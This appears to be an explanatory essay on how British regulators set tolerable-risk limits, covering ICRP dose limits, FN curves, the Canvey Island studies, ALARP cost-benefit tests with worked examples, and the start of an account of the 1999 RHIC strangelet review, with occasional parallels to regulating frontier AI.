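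ICRP had already given up this kind of comparison. In 1977 it based its dose limit for workers on death rates in safe industries. By 1990 it thought the method unsatisfactory, partly because safety standards vary between countries and over time, and partly because the death rates were averages while a dose limit applies to individuals. It also saw little reason to believe that society expects the same standard of safety in every industry.

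ICRP replaced the comparison with a calculation of what several possible limits would mean for someone exposed at that level throughout a 47-year career. At 50 millisieverts a year, the worker would have a more than 8% chance of dying from the radiation and would lose an average of 1.1 years of life expectancy. ICRP judged this too high and chose an average of 20 millisieverts a year, at which the chance of death is 3.6%. By HSE's conversion, that is the same 1 in 1,000 a year. The agreement is some reassurance that the workers' limit did not just result from which industries HSE compared. But ICRP called its own method "inevitably subjective", and it did not ask workers for their consent either. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ICRP task group is now reconsidering what "tolerable"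 should mean, starting from the ethical basis of radiation protection.

HSE could reply that an upper limit marks the point at which an activity must normally stop, regardless of anyone's consent, and that the legal duty should keep most risks far below it. HSE said in 2001 that the limits "rarely bite", and gave yearly death rates of about 1 in 13,000 in farming and related work and 1 in 21,000 in construction. But these figures are also averages for whole industries, so some roofers or tractor drivers could have faced a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000. If HSE is right that the limits rarely bite, most of the protection comes from the duty and from regulators' willingness to enforce it. How regulators should use the framework is still in dispute in 2026.

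HSE relied on public debate instead of individual consent. Holding two long inquiries and publishing a document was a real improvement on leaving the matter to experts, but 24 sets of comments are weak evidence of what the country was willing to tolerate. Compensation is another possible substitute for consent. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* lists both compensation and whether people take the risk voluntarily among the considerations that bear on whether a risk is acceptable. France's state electricity company gave people near its nuclear stations cheaper power and subsidised local amenities. This shares the benefits more fairly, but residents who want neither the discount nor the reactor can avoid the risk only by moving away.

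## Limits on accidents that kill many people: FN curves, 1967 to 2001

The limits on individual risk do not depend on how many people would die together. Suppose a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours, and an accident that would kill all of them happens on average once in 10,000 years. Each neighbour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way in any year, which is just within HSE's limit for the public. That chance would be the same if the plant had only one neighbour, although 10,000 deaths are plainly worse than one. Regulators therefore needed a separate limit for societal risk, and they based it on a type of graph first used in nuclear engineering.

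### Farmer's line

At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety specialist, presented a paper on where to build reactors. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, he wanted engineers to judge reactors by the probability of accidents and suggested a target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year from each reactor. He also drew a line on a graph that had the size of an accident, measured by how much radioactive iodine would escape, on the horizontal axis and how often it might happen on the vertical axis. An accident above the line was too frequent for its size.

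With both axes logarithmic, the line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident releasing ten times as much iodine had to be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power of 1.5). Very large accidents on the line therefore added less to the total risk than smaller ones did. Later British papers used a slope of −1, which requires an accident ten times as large to be only ten times rarer.

Farmer's graph measured iodine rather than deaths, so it could not distinguish a reactor beside a city from one on an empty coast. Each point on it also stood for a single sequence of failures. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, warned that analysts who treated the line as a limit on total risk could underestimate the danger. If twenty different failures could each cause the same release, and each fell just below the line, all would pass, but the release would happen at almost twenty times the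 frequency marked by the line. Farmer had expected only a few accidents to come near the line. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, also warned against reading such a boundary as the actual probability of accidents of each size.

### Canvey Island

Britain's limit for industrial accidents came from a dispute over Canvey Island. About 33,000 people lived there, close to a large concentration of gas, oil and chemical storage, and the only two roads off the island met at one roundabout. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, opposed plans for two oil refineries. In July 1974 he delayed House of Commons business with what he called the longest backbench speech for over a century. A public inquiry the next year recommended withdrawing permission for one refinery and asking experts to study all the area's dangers together.

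HSE began that study in 1976 and published it in June 1978. Braine told Parliament that nobody in Britain had attempted anything like it before (Hansard, 1978). HSE's investigators found that none of the companies had systematically examined the few accidents that might kill people outside their sites. They thought improvements would cut the existing risk by half, and probably by three-quarters, and that the refineries could then go ahead without adding significantly to it. About a thousand residents came to a meeting with the investigators and left unconvinced. Braine called the finding on the refineries "a lunatic conclusion". He also objected that the study hid the much greater danger to families beside the gas terminal by averaging the risk over an area nine miles long.

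After a second study in 1981, the experts estimated that the improved Canvey site had a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident causing at least 1,500 deaths or serious injuries. Their assumptions were cautious, so the figure was more likely to be too high than too low. HSE records that Parliament discussed the Canvey reports and that ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. In 1991, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances used Canvey as its benchmark for ports and transport routes, and set the limit at a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident killing 500 people.

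Canvey is a narrow basis for a national standard. Ministers were deciding about installations that already existed and would have been expensive to move, and many of the people in danger had publicly rejected the experts' advice on building more. Like HSE's limits on individual risk, the Canvey figure reflects the risk people already lived with more than any risk they had chosen to accept.

### Building the curve

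An FN curve shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Each point adds together all accidents at least that severe, which corrects the fault that Okrent identified.

A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents. A fire that would kill 5 people is expected 1 in 1,000 a year, an explosion that would kill 60 is expected 1 in 10,000 a year, and a toxic cloud that would kill 400 is expected 1 in 100,000 a year. The analyst works down from the most severe accident, keeping a running total of the frequencies.

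| Accident | Deaths (N) | Its own yearly frequency | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Explosion | 60 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Fire | 5 | 0.001 | 0.00111 |

These figures form a staircase on the graph. F is 0.00111 for 1 to 5 deaths, because all three accidents would kill at least 5 people. It drops to 0.00011 for 6 to 60 deaths and to 0.00001 for 61 to 400. Beyond 400 it is zero, because none of the accidents could kill more people. A real study would include many more accidents and split each one by wind, time of day and anything else that affects the number of deaths.

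Analysts can also draw the curve from past accidents, as HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does for road, rail and air travel between 1967 and 2001. The record is usually good for small, common accidents, but London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out that there is little or no experience of the rarest ones, so their frequencies have to come from risk analysis. The right-hand end of an FN curve, which shows the worst disasters, is therefore the least certain.

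Regulators and analysts have tried to allow for this uncertainty. Canadian proposals of 1978 required designers of nuclear plants to assume that each safety system would be unavailable at least once in every 1,000 times it was needed, however reliable they thought it was. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that the proposals had difficulty accommodating earthquakes and sabotage, which do not arise from faulty components. Another analyst, Bowen, thought it pointless to demand extremely low frequencies that nobody could demonstrate. He preferred a moderate limit, with very high confidence that a plant met it. He observed that after a disaster it would be hard to tell whether people had been unlucky or had relied on an analysis that badly underestimated the risk.

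### The limit of 2001 and its rivals

In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 people or more at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. At the invented site, only the explosion and the toxic cloud would kill that many. Their combined frequency is 0.00011 a year, or about 1 in 9,100, so the site is within the limit.

HSE's criterion fixes a single point on the graph, and a complete line also needs a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of major chemical sites that the regulator has since withdrawn, assumed a slope of −1. On such a line F multiplied by N is always the same, and here it is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. The line is therefore:

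F(N) = 0.01/N

An analyst needs to test the invented site only at the right-hand end of each step, where the curve comes closest to the line. The site is at 56% of the limit for 5 deaths (0.002), 66% for 60 deaths and 40% for 400 deaths. The site is within the limit everywhere, though the ALARP duty still applies.

HSE traced its 2001 figure to Canvey and said that the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances had endorsed the limit. But the committee's own line, also drawn from Canvey, allowed 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.1/N. It permitted any given number of deaths ten times as often as the 2001 line does. HSE's explanation of the 2001 figure does not account for the difference.

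Other regulators differ by much more. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the numbers that national nuclear regulators use. The Dutch limit for accidents killing more than ten people outside a plant is 0.001/N². Britain's nuclear regulator has two figures for accidents that kill 100 people. New sites should at least meet a "basic safety level" of 1 in 100,000 a year. The regulator will generally not spend time seeking improvements once the risk is below a "basic safety objective" of 1 in 10 million a year.

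The invented site has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 or more people, so whether it passes depends on which of these standards applies.

| Standard | Highest yearly frequency for 100 or more deaths | Result for the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| British transport study, 1991 | 1 in 1,000 | Passes easily |
| British industrial sites, 2001 | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| British nuclear sites, basic safety level | 1 in 100,000 | Exactly at the level |
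| Dutch nuclear plants | 1 in 10 million | Exceeds the limit 100 times over |

The comparison is rough, because the standards apply to different industries and the Dutch one counts deaths from the direct effects of radiation but not from later cancers. Even so, differences in definition can't explain a range of 10,000 to 1. The range reflects different judgements about how much risk people should have to bear from each industry, and about how much worse it is when many die at once. The gap between the Dutch line and the British line of 2001 also widens with the size of the accident, with the Dutch line 100 times stricter at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000.

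A regulator can go further and draw a vertical line on the graph, ruling out accidents above a certain size almost regardless of how rare they are. Hong Kong's guidelines for hazardous installations set this line at 1,000 deaths. The regulator then does not have to rely on tiny, doubtful probabilities, but the limit can apply only to an activity whose worst accident has a known maximum size.

### What the slope expresses

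The slope determines how much rarer a larger accident must be. With a slope of −1, one accident that kills 100 people counts the same as 100 accidents that kill one person each. A steeper line reflects what risk analysts call aversion, the view that one large accident is worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

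In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj calculates what a steep slope implies in money. He starts from 7 million Swiss francs as the value of preventing a fatality, the sum used in public decisions for reducing expected deaths by one. Under a slope of −2, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts 100 times as much, or 700 million francs, so the whole accident counts for about 69 billion francs more than 100 separate deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the extra amount is nearly 7 trillion francs. With a slope of −3, it is about 7,000 trillion, which Høj compares with the world's yearly output of less than 100 trillion.

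Large accidents can cause harm beyond the deaths, as Chernobyl did, so giving them some extra weight is reasonable. But the amount of wider harm varies. A plane crash that kills 200 people on board leaves the surrounding region intact, while a reactor accident that kills far fewer may empty a town for decades. A slope bases the extra weight only on the number of deaths. Høj recommends estimating the wider damage directly, which seems better where analysts know enough to do it.

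Regulators can also express aversion by being stricter with some kinds of hazard than with others. In 1977 a British construction research body proposed limits on the chance that a structure would collapse. The limit fell in proportion to the number of people likely to be in or near the structure. For the same number of people, it was 1,000 times lower for dams and places of assembly than for towers and offshore structures.

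HSE itself moved away from building aversion into a formula. Its guidance for chemical inspectors says that researchers had questioned the practice and that inspectors should rely mainly on the expected number of deaths.

### Expected deaths along the line

For the invented site, the expected number of deaths, or long-run yearly average, is:

(5 × 0.001) + (60 × 0.0001) + (400 × 0.00001) = 0.015

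That is one death in about 67 years on average, although in practice most of the deaths would come in rare disasters separated by long periods with none. The same figure can be read from the FN curve by adding up its height at every number of deaths:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

The two methods agree because an accident that kills five people contributes to F(1), F(2), F(3), F(4) and F(5), so the sum includes it once for each death. The invented site's curve has 5 values of 0.00111, 55 of 0.00011 and 340 of 0.00001, which again add up to 0.015.

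This sum shows how many deaths the British line would allow at a site that reached the limit for every size of accident. If the largest possible accident kills M people, the total is:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

For large M this is close to 0.01 × (ln M + 0.58), where ln is the natural logarithm. The total therefore rises very slowly as the worst case gets bigger.

| Largest possible accident | Expected deaths per year along 0.01/N |
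|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 0.075 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion deaths (roughly everyone alive) | 0.23 |

HSE's guidance set the boundary of the top region at an expected loss of 75,000 lives. That figure matches the first row of the table if HSE was counting deaths per million years and assumed that the worst accident would kill 1,000 people.

Allowing for the death of everyone on Earth only triples the total because the line is extremely strict for the largest accidents. It would permit an accident that killed 8.3 billion people no more than about once in 830 billion years, and no test or operating record could establish a frequency that low. Each tenfold increase in the worst case adds about 0.023 deaths a year, so the total grows slowly but has no upper limit. The total does have a limit under the Dutch line, whose values for all accidents killing more than ten people add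 up to about 0.0001 deaths a year, however large the worst case.

Extending a limit meant for industrial sites to the whole human population is only arithmetic, and HSE did not endorse this use. The calculation also treats the loss of everyone as equal to the same number of separate deaths, and whether that is right is a separate question.

### The case against criterion lines

Evans and Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. They recommended minimising the average harm instead.

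Part of their objection is that only one point on the curve affects the result. To test a site, the analyst divides F(N) by the limit at every number of deaths and takes the highest ratio. The site passes if that ratio is 1 or less. Høj gives an example using the line 0.01/N. A system with a single possible accident that just reaches the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system that reaches the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000 has 0.075. By this test, the two are equally tolerable, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average.

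The charge of inconsistency is more serious. If two systems are each just tolerable, then considering them together should not change the verdict, since nothing about either of them has changed. The combined limit should be the sum of the two separate limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample based on the line 1/N, with frequencies chosen for easy arithmetic:

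- System A has accidents that kill 10 people, at a frequency of 0.1 a year. The limit for 10 deaths is 1/10, so A is exactly at the limit.
- System B has accidents that kill 100 people, at 0.01 a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1/100, so B is also exactly at the limit.
- Together, A and B have a limit of 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, which is 55% of it. Accidents that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year against a limit of 0.02, which is 50%.

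The combined system now appears to be well below the limit, because A uses up its allowance only for accidents of up to 10 deaths, which leaves its allowance for larger accidents to offset B's. If both systems had accidents one and a half times as often, each would fail on its own, but together they would pass, at 83% of the limit. An owner could therefore get two intolerable plants judged tolerable by putting them in the same safety report.

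Evans and Verlander's alternative avoids this. The analyst gives each accident a "disutility", a number for how bad it would be, multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results, as in HSE's sum of detriments. If every death counts equally, A and B each have an expected toll of 1 death a year and together they have 2, so combining them changes nothing. The analyst can also express aversion to large accidents by making disutility rise more than in proportion to the number of deaths, and the totals still add up correctly.

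The drawback is that someone must choose the disutilities. HSE said that adding up or comparing such risks might require weights that people did not generally agree on, for example for a child's death relative to an elderly person's, or for irreversible effects on future generations. FN lines do not really solve this problem, because counting every death as one and setting the slope of the line are both choices of weights.

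HSE also defended FN curves as a way to compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. It admitted the method had drawbacks but called it "a helpful tool if used sensibly" in the absence of much else. The curve contains information that an average leaves out. A site that kills one person every ten years and a site that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years have the same expected deaths, but they need very different emergency plans. Evans and Verlander's proof counts against letting a line across the curve settle the decision, but not against drawing the curve.

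The proof is a weaker objection if regulators use the line to pick out sites for closer study. HSE's practice at chemical sites was nearer to this than its 2001 wording suggests. Its guidance for inspectors labelled the top region for societal risk "highly uncomfortable" instead of intolerable, and said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. Companies were to make low-cost or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and larger ones when old plant came up for replacement. The limit therefore gave people living near a chemical works little protection of its own.

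### One site and a whole industry

HSE's limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", which means all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, an entire cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The definition stops a company from dividing a dangerous site on paper so that each part passes. But it also gives a pipeline hundreds of miles long the same allowance as one factory, and it does not limit the number of factories.

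Britain has about 1,700 major hazard sites, according to *Modelling the human and economic costs of major industrial accidents*. If every site were exactly at the limit, accidents killing 50 people or more would happen 0.34 times a year (1,700 × 1/5,000), or about once every three years. A country could therefore suffer regular disasters even if each site met the standard, though nobody expects every site to be at its limit.

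One solution is to divide a national total among the plants. G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did this for nuclear power in the late 1970s. He suggested that all of Britain's reactors together should pose about as much risk as meteorites do, assumed that there would be 100 reactors, and gave each a hundredth of the total. The limit for each reactor then becomes stricter as the industry grows, so the regulator has to predict how many reactors there will be or keep revising the limit. A new operator could also put existing plants over the limit even though nothing at those plants had changed.

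The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances tried to work in the opposite direction, from one site to the country. It multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey by the tonnage handled in all of Britain. The committee was willing to use the result as a "scrutiny level", a point at which the national risk deserved special study, but it could not decide whether that level, or any other, would be intolerable for the nation.

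The same problem affects small decisions. HSE had assessed more than 5,000 proposals to build near hazardous sites in 15 years, and found that each would add very little to the national risk, but that together they would eventually add a significant amount. A limit on frontier AI risk could likewise apply to one model, one developer or all developers together, and this choice may determine whether an estimated risk is above or below the limit.

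## How the regulator tests whether more safety is required, since 2001

Companies must keep reducing risk even when it is already below the limits, so inspectors need a way to decide when a company has done enough. On 13 December 2001 HSE issued *Reducing risks, protecting people*, along with guidance for its own staff on applying the ALARP duty. HSE is now reviewing the staff guidance (HSE, 2025).

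HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, such as whether to propose new regulations. Many companies wanted to follow the same process, and HSE welcomed this as long as they allowed for the difference between their position and a regulator's. HSE can consider how a hazard affects society, while a company usually assesses only the risks from its own business. An AI developer that borrows the method would need to make the same allowance.

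HSE works in six stages. It decides whether it should deal with a problem, describes the risk, compares the possible responses, chooses one, puts it into effect and later checks the results. If it learns something new, it can return to an earlier stage.

The process does not always need numbers. Pinner Fair brings about 50,000 people into the narrow centre of a London suburb. In 1993 HSE staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the rides, compared what they saw with published standards, and considered the views of residents and the police. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers changed the layout and management of the fair, and HSE found significant improvements the next year.

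Even when HSE has figures for a risk, it may give other factors more weight. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities. Few people had died this way, and HSE normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. Public consultation showed that people expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of children, and HSE gave this more weight than the low risk to each child.

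### Good practice comes first

An inspector first checks that the company has identified the hazards that could foreseeably hurt someone. HSE expects a demolition contractor to plan for a building's collapse, but does not expect this of the owner of a sound office building. The owner of a major chemical site has to consider even a severe earthquake, because it could set off an even greater disaster.

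HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person rather than an actual one. For a nuclear site, this might be a child who never leaves the nearest house. Under this method, an employer can't make a dangerous job look safe by replacing each worker before anyone has been exposed for long.

The company must then apply relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. For example, an employer must guard a machine's moving parts even if someone uses the machine for only a minute, and can't argue that so short an exposure makes the risk negligible.

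ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the nuclear regulator's 2025 guide for its inspectors, ranks sources of good practice by how much weight they carry. Officially approved codes of practice come first, followed by regulators' own guidance, then standards from other official, professional and industry bodies, and finally an industry's unwritten practices. An employer prosecuted after ignoring an approved code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The other sources have no such legal status, so a company may use a different method if it is at least as safe.

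HSE recognises an industry's standard as good practice only if it is satisfied that the standard takes proper account of risks and costs, removes hazards where possible, and minimises reliance on people following procedures. A safeguard would not qualify merely because several AI developers had adopted it. Good practice need not be best practice, which usually goes beyond what the law demands.

In the great majority of cases, HSE can decide whether a company has done enough by referring to good practice. HSE reasons that whoever set the standard has already balanced the cost against the risk, so each company need not repeat the analysis. This depends on the standard being up to date and suited to the case. HSE's inspectors of chemical sites were told that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. For new or unusual hazards, ONR treats good practice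 as only a starting point.

### What more could the company do?

Where good practice is not enough, ONR completes the test by asking what more the company could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it.

The company starts with the safest options. Replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn is better than keeping less of the flammable fluid on site, and both are better than relying on an alarm or protective clothing. HSE's nuclear inspectors would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, however carefully its operators behaved, because under some conditions its cooling water could turn to steam and speed up the nuclear reaction.

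*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, explains how to compare the options. The company must judge each measure, and each combination of measures, against the same starting point, normally the plant as it stands. It must then adopt everything that is reasonably practicable. It may not choose a less protective option, even a much cheaper one, if a more protective one is also reasonably practicable.

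A measure can also move risk from one group to another. If a factory stores a toxic liquid in drums instead of one large tank, a leak is less likely to harm the neighbours, but workers face a new danger each time they change a drum. The company has to subtract the added risk to the workers from the benefit to the neighbours.

### The cost test

Often the answer is obvious without a calculation. When it is not, the company may compare the cost of a measure with the value of the harm it would prevent. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft, lets a company refuse a measure if the cost divided by the benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". If the only benefit is fewer deaths, the company must adopt the measure unless:

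cost > disproportion factor × expected deaths averted × value of preventing a fatality

A full analysis would also count injuries and the costs of evacuation and clean-up.

In 2001, HSE used about £1 million as the value of preventing a fatality, a figure it took from the government's appraisals of road schemes. It doubled this for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. The value is meant to rise with incomes as well as prices. HSE has more recently assumed growth of about 2% a year above inflation, so the 2001 figure is too low for use today.

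The disproportion factor quantifies the bias towards safety that the Court of Appeal expressed in *Edwards*. According to ONR, John Locke, a former head of HSE, told the Sizewell B inquiry that the factor should be up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about 2 where the risk was low and around 10 where it was high. The withdrawn note for inspectors gave a similar range, from at least 1, and possibly 2, close to the broadly acceptable region to at least 10 at the boundary of the intolerable region. Slides from a meeting of the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2006), describe a factor above about 30 as rare.

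HSE also restricts what counts as a cost. A company can include the cost of installing and running the measure and any production it loses as a direct result, but it must subtract savings, such as those from less damage to its plant. It can't count the cost of a luxury version when a standard one would do. If a power station can fit new equipment during a shutdown that was already planned, it can count only the cost of any extra days the work adds to the shutdown.

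### A worked example

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A new shutdown system costing £500,000 would cut the annual chance to 1 in 50,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The value of preventing a fatality is £2 million, an illustrative figure.

The system lowers the yearly probability by 0.00008 (1/10,000 − 1/50,000). The expected deaths averted are:

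0.00008 × 20 deaths × 25 years = 0.04

The system costs £500,000 and would avert an expected 0.04 deaths, a benefit worth £80,000 at £2 million per death. The cost is 6.25 times the benefit, or £12.5 million for each death averted. If the disproportion factor is 10, the company has to spend up to £800,000, so it must install the system. If the factor is 3, the limit falls to £240,000 and the company may refuse.

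The right factor depends on who the 20 people are. If they live in the nearest houses and are always at home, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way every year, which is the upper limit for the public. A factor of 10 then applies, and the company must pay for the system. If they are employees, the same chance is a tenth of the limit for workers. Locke's factor for workers was at most 3, so the company need not pay, even though the system would save just as many lives.

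Now suppose 2,000 people live nearby and each is equally likely to be among the 20 victims. Each person's yearly risk is only 1 in a million, which points to a factor of 1 or 2. But inspectors consider societal risk separately, and a measure justified on either ground is compulsory. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 20 deaths is a fifth of the limit set by the British line of 2001, but well above the level at which HSE would no longer be concerned. An inspector would have to use judgement and could reasonably decide either way.

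The result also depends on estimates of accident frequency, which HSE told inspectors could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. HSE also discounts future costs and benefits, because people prefer to have benefits sooner and pay later. The usual rate is 3.5% a year, but the rate for health and safety benefits is about 1.5% because the value of safety grows over time.

| Assumption | Value of the benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of 3? | Required at a factor of 10? |
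|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, no discounting | £80,000 | 6.25 | No | Yes |
| Benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | £66,000 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| Accident ten times more likely | £800,000 | 0.625 | Yes | Yes |
| Accident ten times less likely | £8,000 | 62.5 | No | No |

An error in the probability can matter more than the choice of factor. If a company uses such a calculation to justify refusing a safety measure, HSE therefore expects the company to vary its assumptions and show whether the answer changes. In this example the answer does change, so the calculation alone would be a poor reason to refuse.

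Neither regulator accepts a cost-benefit analysis as a company's whole case, and ONR says that such an analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. If a plant's risk is still intolerable after the company has taken every reasonably practicable measure, ONR expects the company to stop operating the plant, unless stopping would be more dangerous.

### When the probabilities are unreliable

HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. Engineers are uncertain when they know that a crack could burst a pressure vessel but not how fast it will grow, and ignorant when nobody has thought of the crack. More data or better models may reduce uncertainty, though some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that they remain hard to predict. HSE can address ignorance only by consulting a wide range of experts and publishing its thinking early enough for others to notice what it has missed.

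As uncertainty grows, HSE demands stricter precautions, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. If the consequences are clear but the likelihood is not, HSE moves towards assuming that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. If the consequences are unclear, it assumes specific ones. For example, it may regulate a chemical suspected of causing cancer as though it does.

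HSE takes this precautionary approach only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary risk assessment. Good reason could be a similarity to something known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about, which other experts have reviewed if necessary. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, but it gives some weight to a thorough search that repeatedly finds no such evidence.

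Analysts can use scenarios instead of probabilities, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. HSE says the choice of scenario should depend on how uncertain the analysts are, and the scenarios should reflect what could really happen. This leaves much to judgement. If the analysts in the worked example had assumed 200 deaths instead of 20, the benefit would have been ten times greater and the company would have had to install the system whatever disproportion factor was used.

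The note for hazardous installations told inspectors to take a precautionary approach when the evidence was too weak to confidently rule out a safety measure because of its cost. Where an accident could kill many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable, so a company can't refuse a sensible precaution by citing a very small probability that nobody can check.

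Better information about a risk does not by itself reduce it. HSE gives the example of frequent inspections of a critical component. These may show more accurately how likely the component is to fail, but failure becomes less likely only if someone repairs it. Similarly, testing an AI model for dangerous abilities does not make it safer unless someone acts on the results.

Occasionally HSE concludes that no precaution would work well enough. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent cause of cancer, in 1967. It readily turns from a solid into a vapour, so preventing workers' exposure is very hard. HSE said in 2001 that such bans were rare, partly because technology can now control most industrial risks.

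### Objections to the test

Critics can fairly call the disproportion factors arbitrary. HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula itself. The consultancy NERA recommended in *Economic impact of ONR regulation* that the nuclear regulator refine its guidance on gross disproportion.

The factors can also lead to inefficient spending. At £2 million per fatality, a company with a factor of 10 must spend up to £20 million for each death it averts, while one with a factor of 2 must spend only up to £4 million. If money could move from the first company to the second, it might save more lives.

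HSE responds to the charge of arbitrariness by saying that circumstances vary too much for one formula. There are also good reasons to use a higher factor where the risk is greater. The people closest to the limit bear an unusually large share of the danger, so it is fair to spend more on protecting them. A high factor also gives some protection if the company has underestimated the risk. But a single number can't account precisely for both fairness and underestimated risk. These arguments support spending more than the value of the benefit, but they don't show that the right multiple is 10 rather than 5 or 20.

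Public reaction can also change the factor. In an earlier version of the inspectors' note, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, HSE accepted that a measure might be grossly disproportionate before an accident but not after it. Its example was covering certain tanks of liquefied gas with earth. An accident would be a sound reason to demand more if it showed that the original risk estimate was too low, but HSE attributed the change to public concern or the recommendations of an inquiry. Two identical plants could therefore face different demands depending on recent news coverage.

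HSE says the value of preventing a fatality describes small reductions in risk, in response to the moral objection that nobody should put a price on life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The sum is not what anyone would accept in return for certain death or what a court would award to a family in compensation.

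Rejecting a safety measure implies that the deaths it might prevent do not justify its cost, even if the regulator states no value for preventing a death. Without a stated value, the implied one can differ wildly between decisions. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* argues that using evidence-based values more widely would increase protection in some areas and reduce it where the benefits do not justify the cost. This is a good argument for using some figure, but a weaker one for applying a figure based on road safety to people who live beside a chemical works and, unlike most drivers, did not choose the risk.

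The most practical objection is that the company usually supplies the numbers. It gains by overstating the cost of a precaution and understating the risk, and it often knows far more about both than the inspector. HSE and ONR tell their staff to look for inflated costs, and the company has to prove its case if it ends up in court. These checks help only if the regulator can judge the figures. NERA recommended that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose.

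The company also draws up the list of possible measures. Under HSE's note for hazardous installations, the risk is as low as reasonably practicable if neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify a further measure worth considering. Someone is likely to notice a missing measure in an old industry with many engineers and a long record of accidents, but the list for a new technology may be short because few people have had time to think of measures.

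Nuclear companies complain that regulators ask for too much proof. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) records that they find it difficult to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that this has sometimes led to excessive caution, extra cost and delay. It encourages companies and regulators to use judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates where extensive analysis is unnecessary. This is sensible when a measure costs a hundred times its benefit, or a hundredth of it. Such estimates would not settle the case of the £500,000 shutdown system, because an order-of-magnitude error in the probability reverses the answer.

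## Catastrophes with no clear upper bound, from 1999

HSE's limits and cost test require an estimate of how many people an accident could kill. In 1999, physicists had to defend an experiment that critics feared could kill everyone. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was about to start colliding gold nuclei at close to the speed of light, and some people worried that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these fears but mentioned a second possible disaster, which the media took up even though he called it "not plausible".

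The second disaster involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If the collisions produced a stable, negatively charged strangelet, it might attract nearby nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

### The Moon as evidence

Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a report of September 1999 that they revised the next year. They concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. They also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe. On the Moon's surface alone, iron nuclei have collided about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an earlier accelerator without destroying the Moon. RHIC would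 produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

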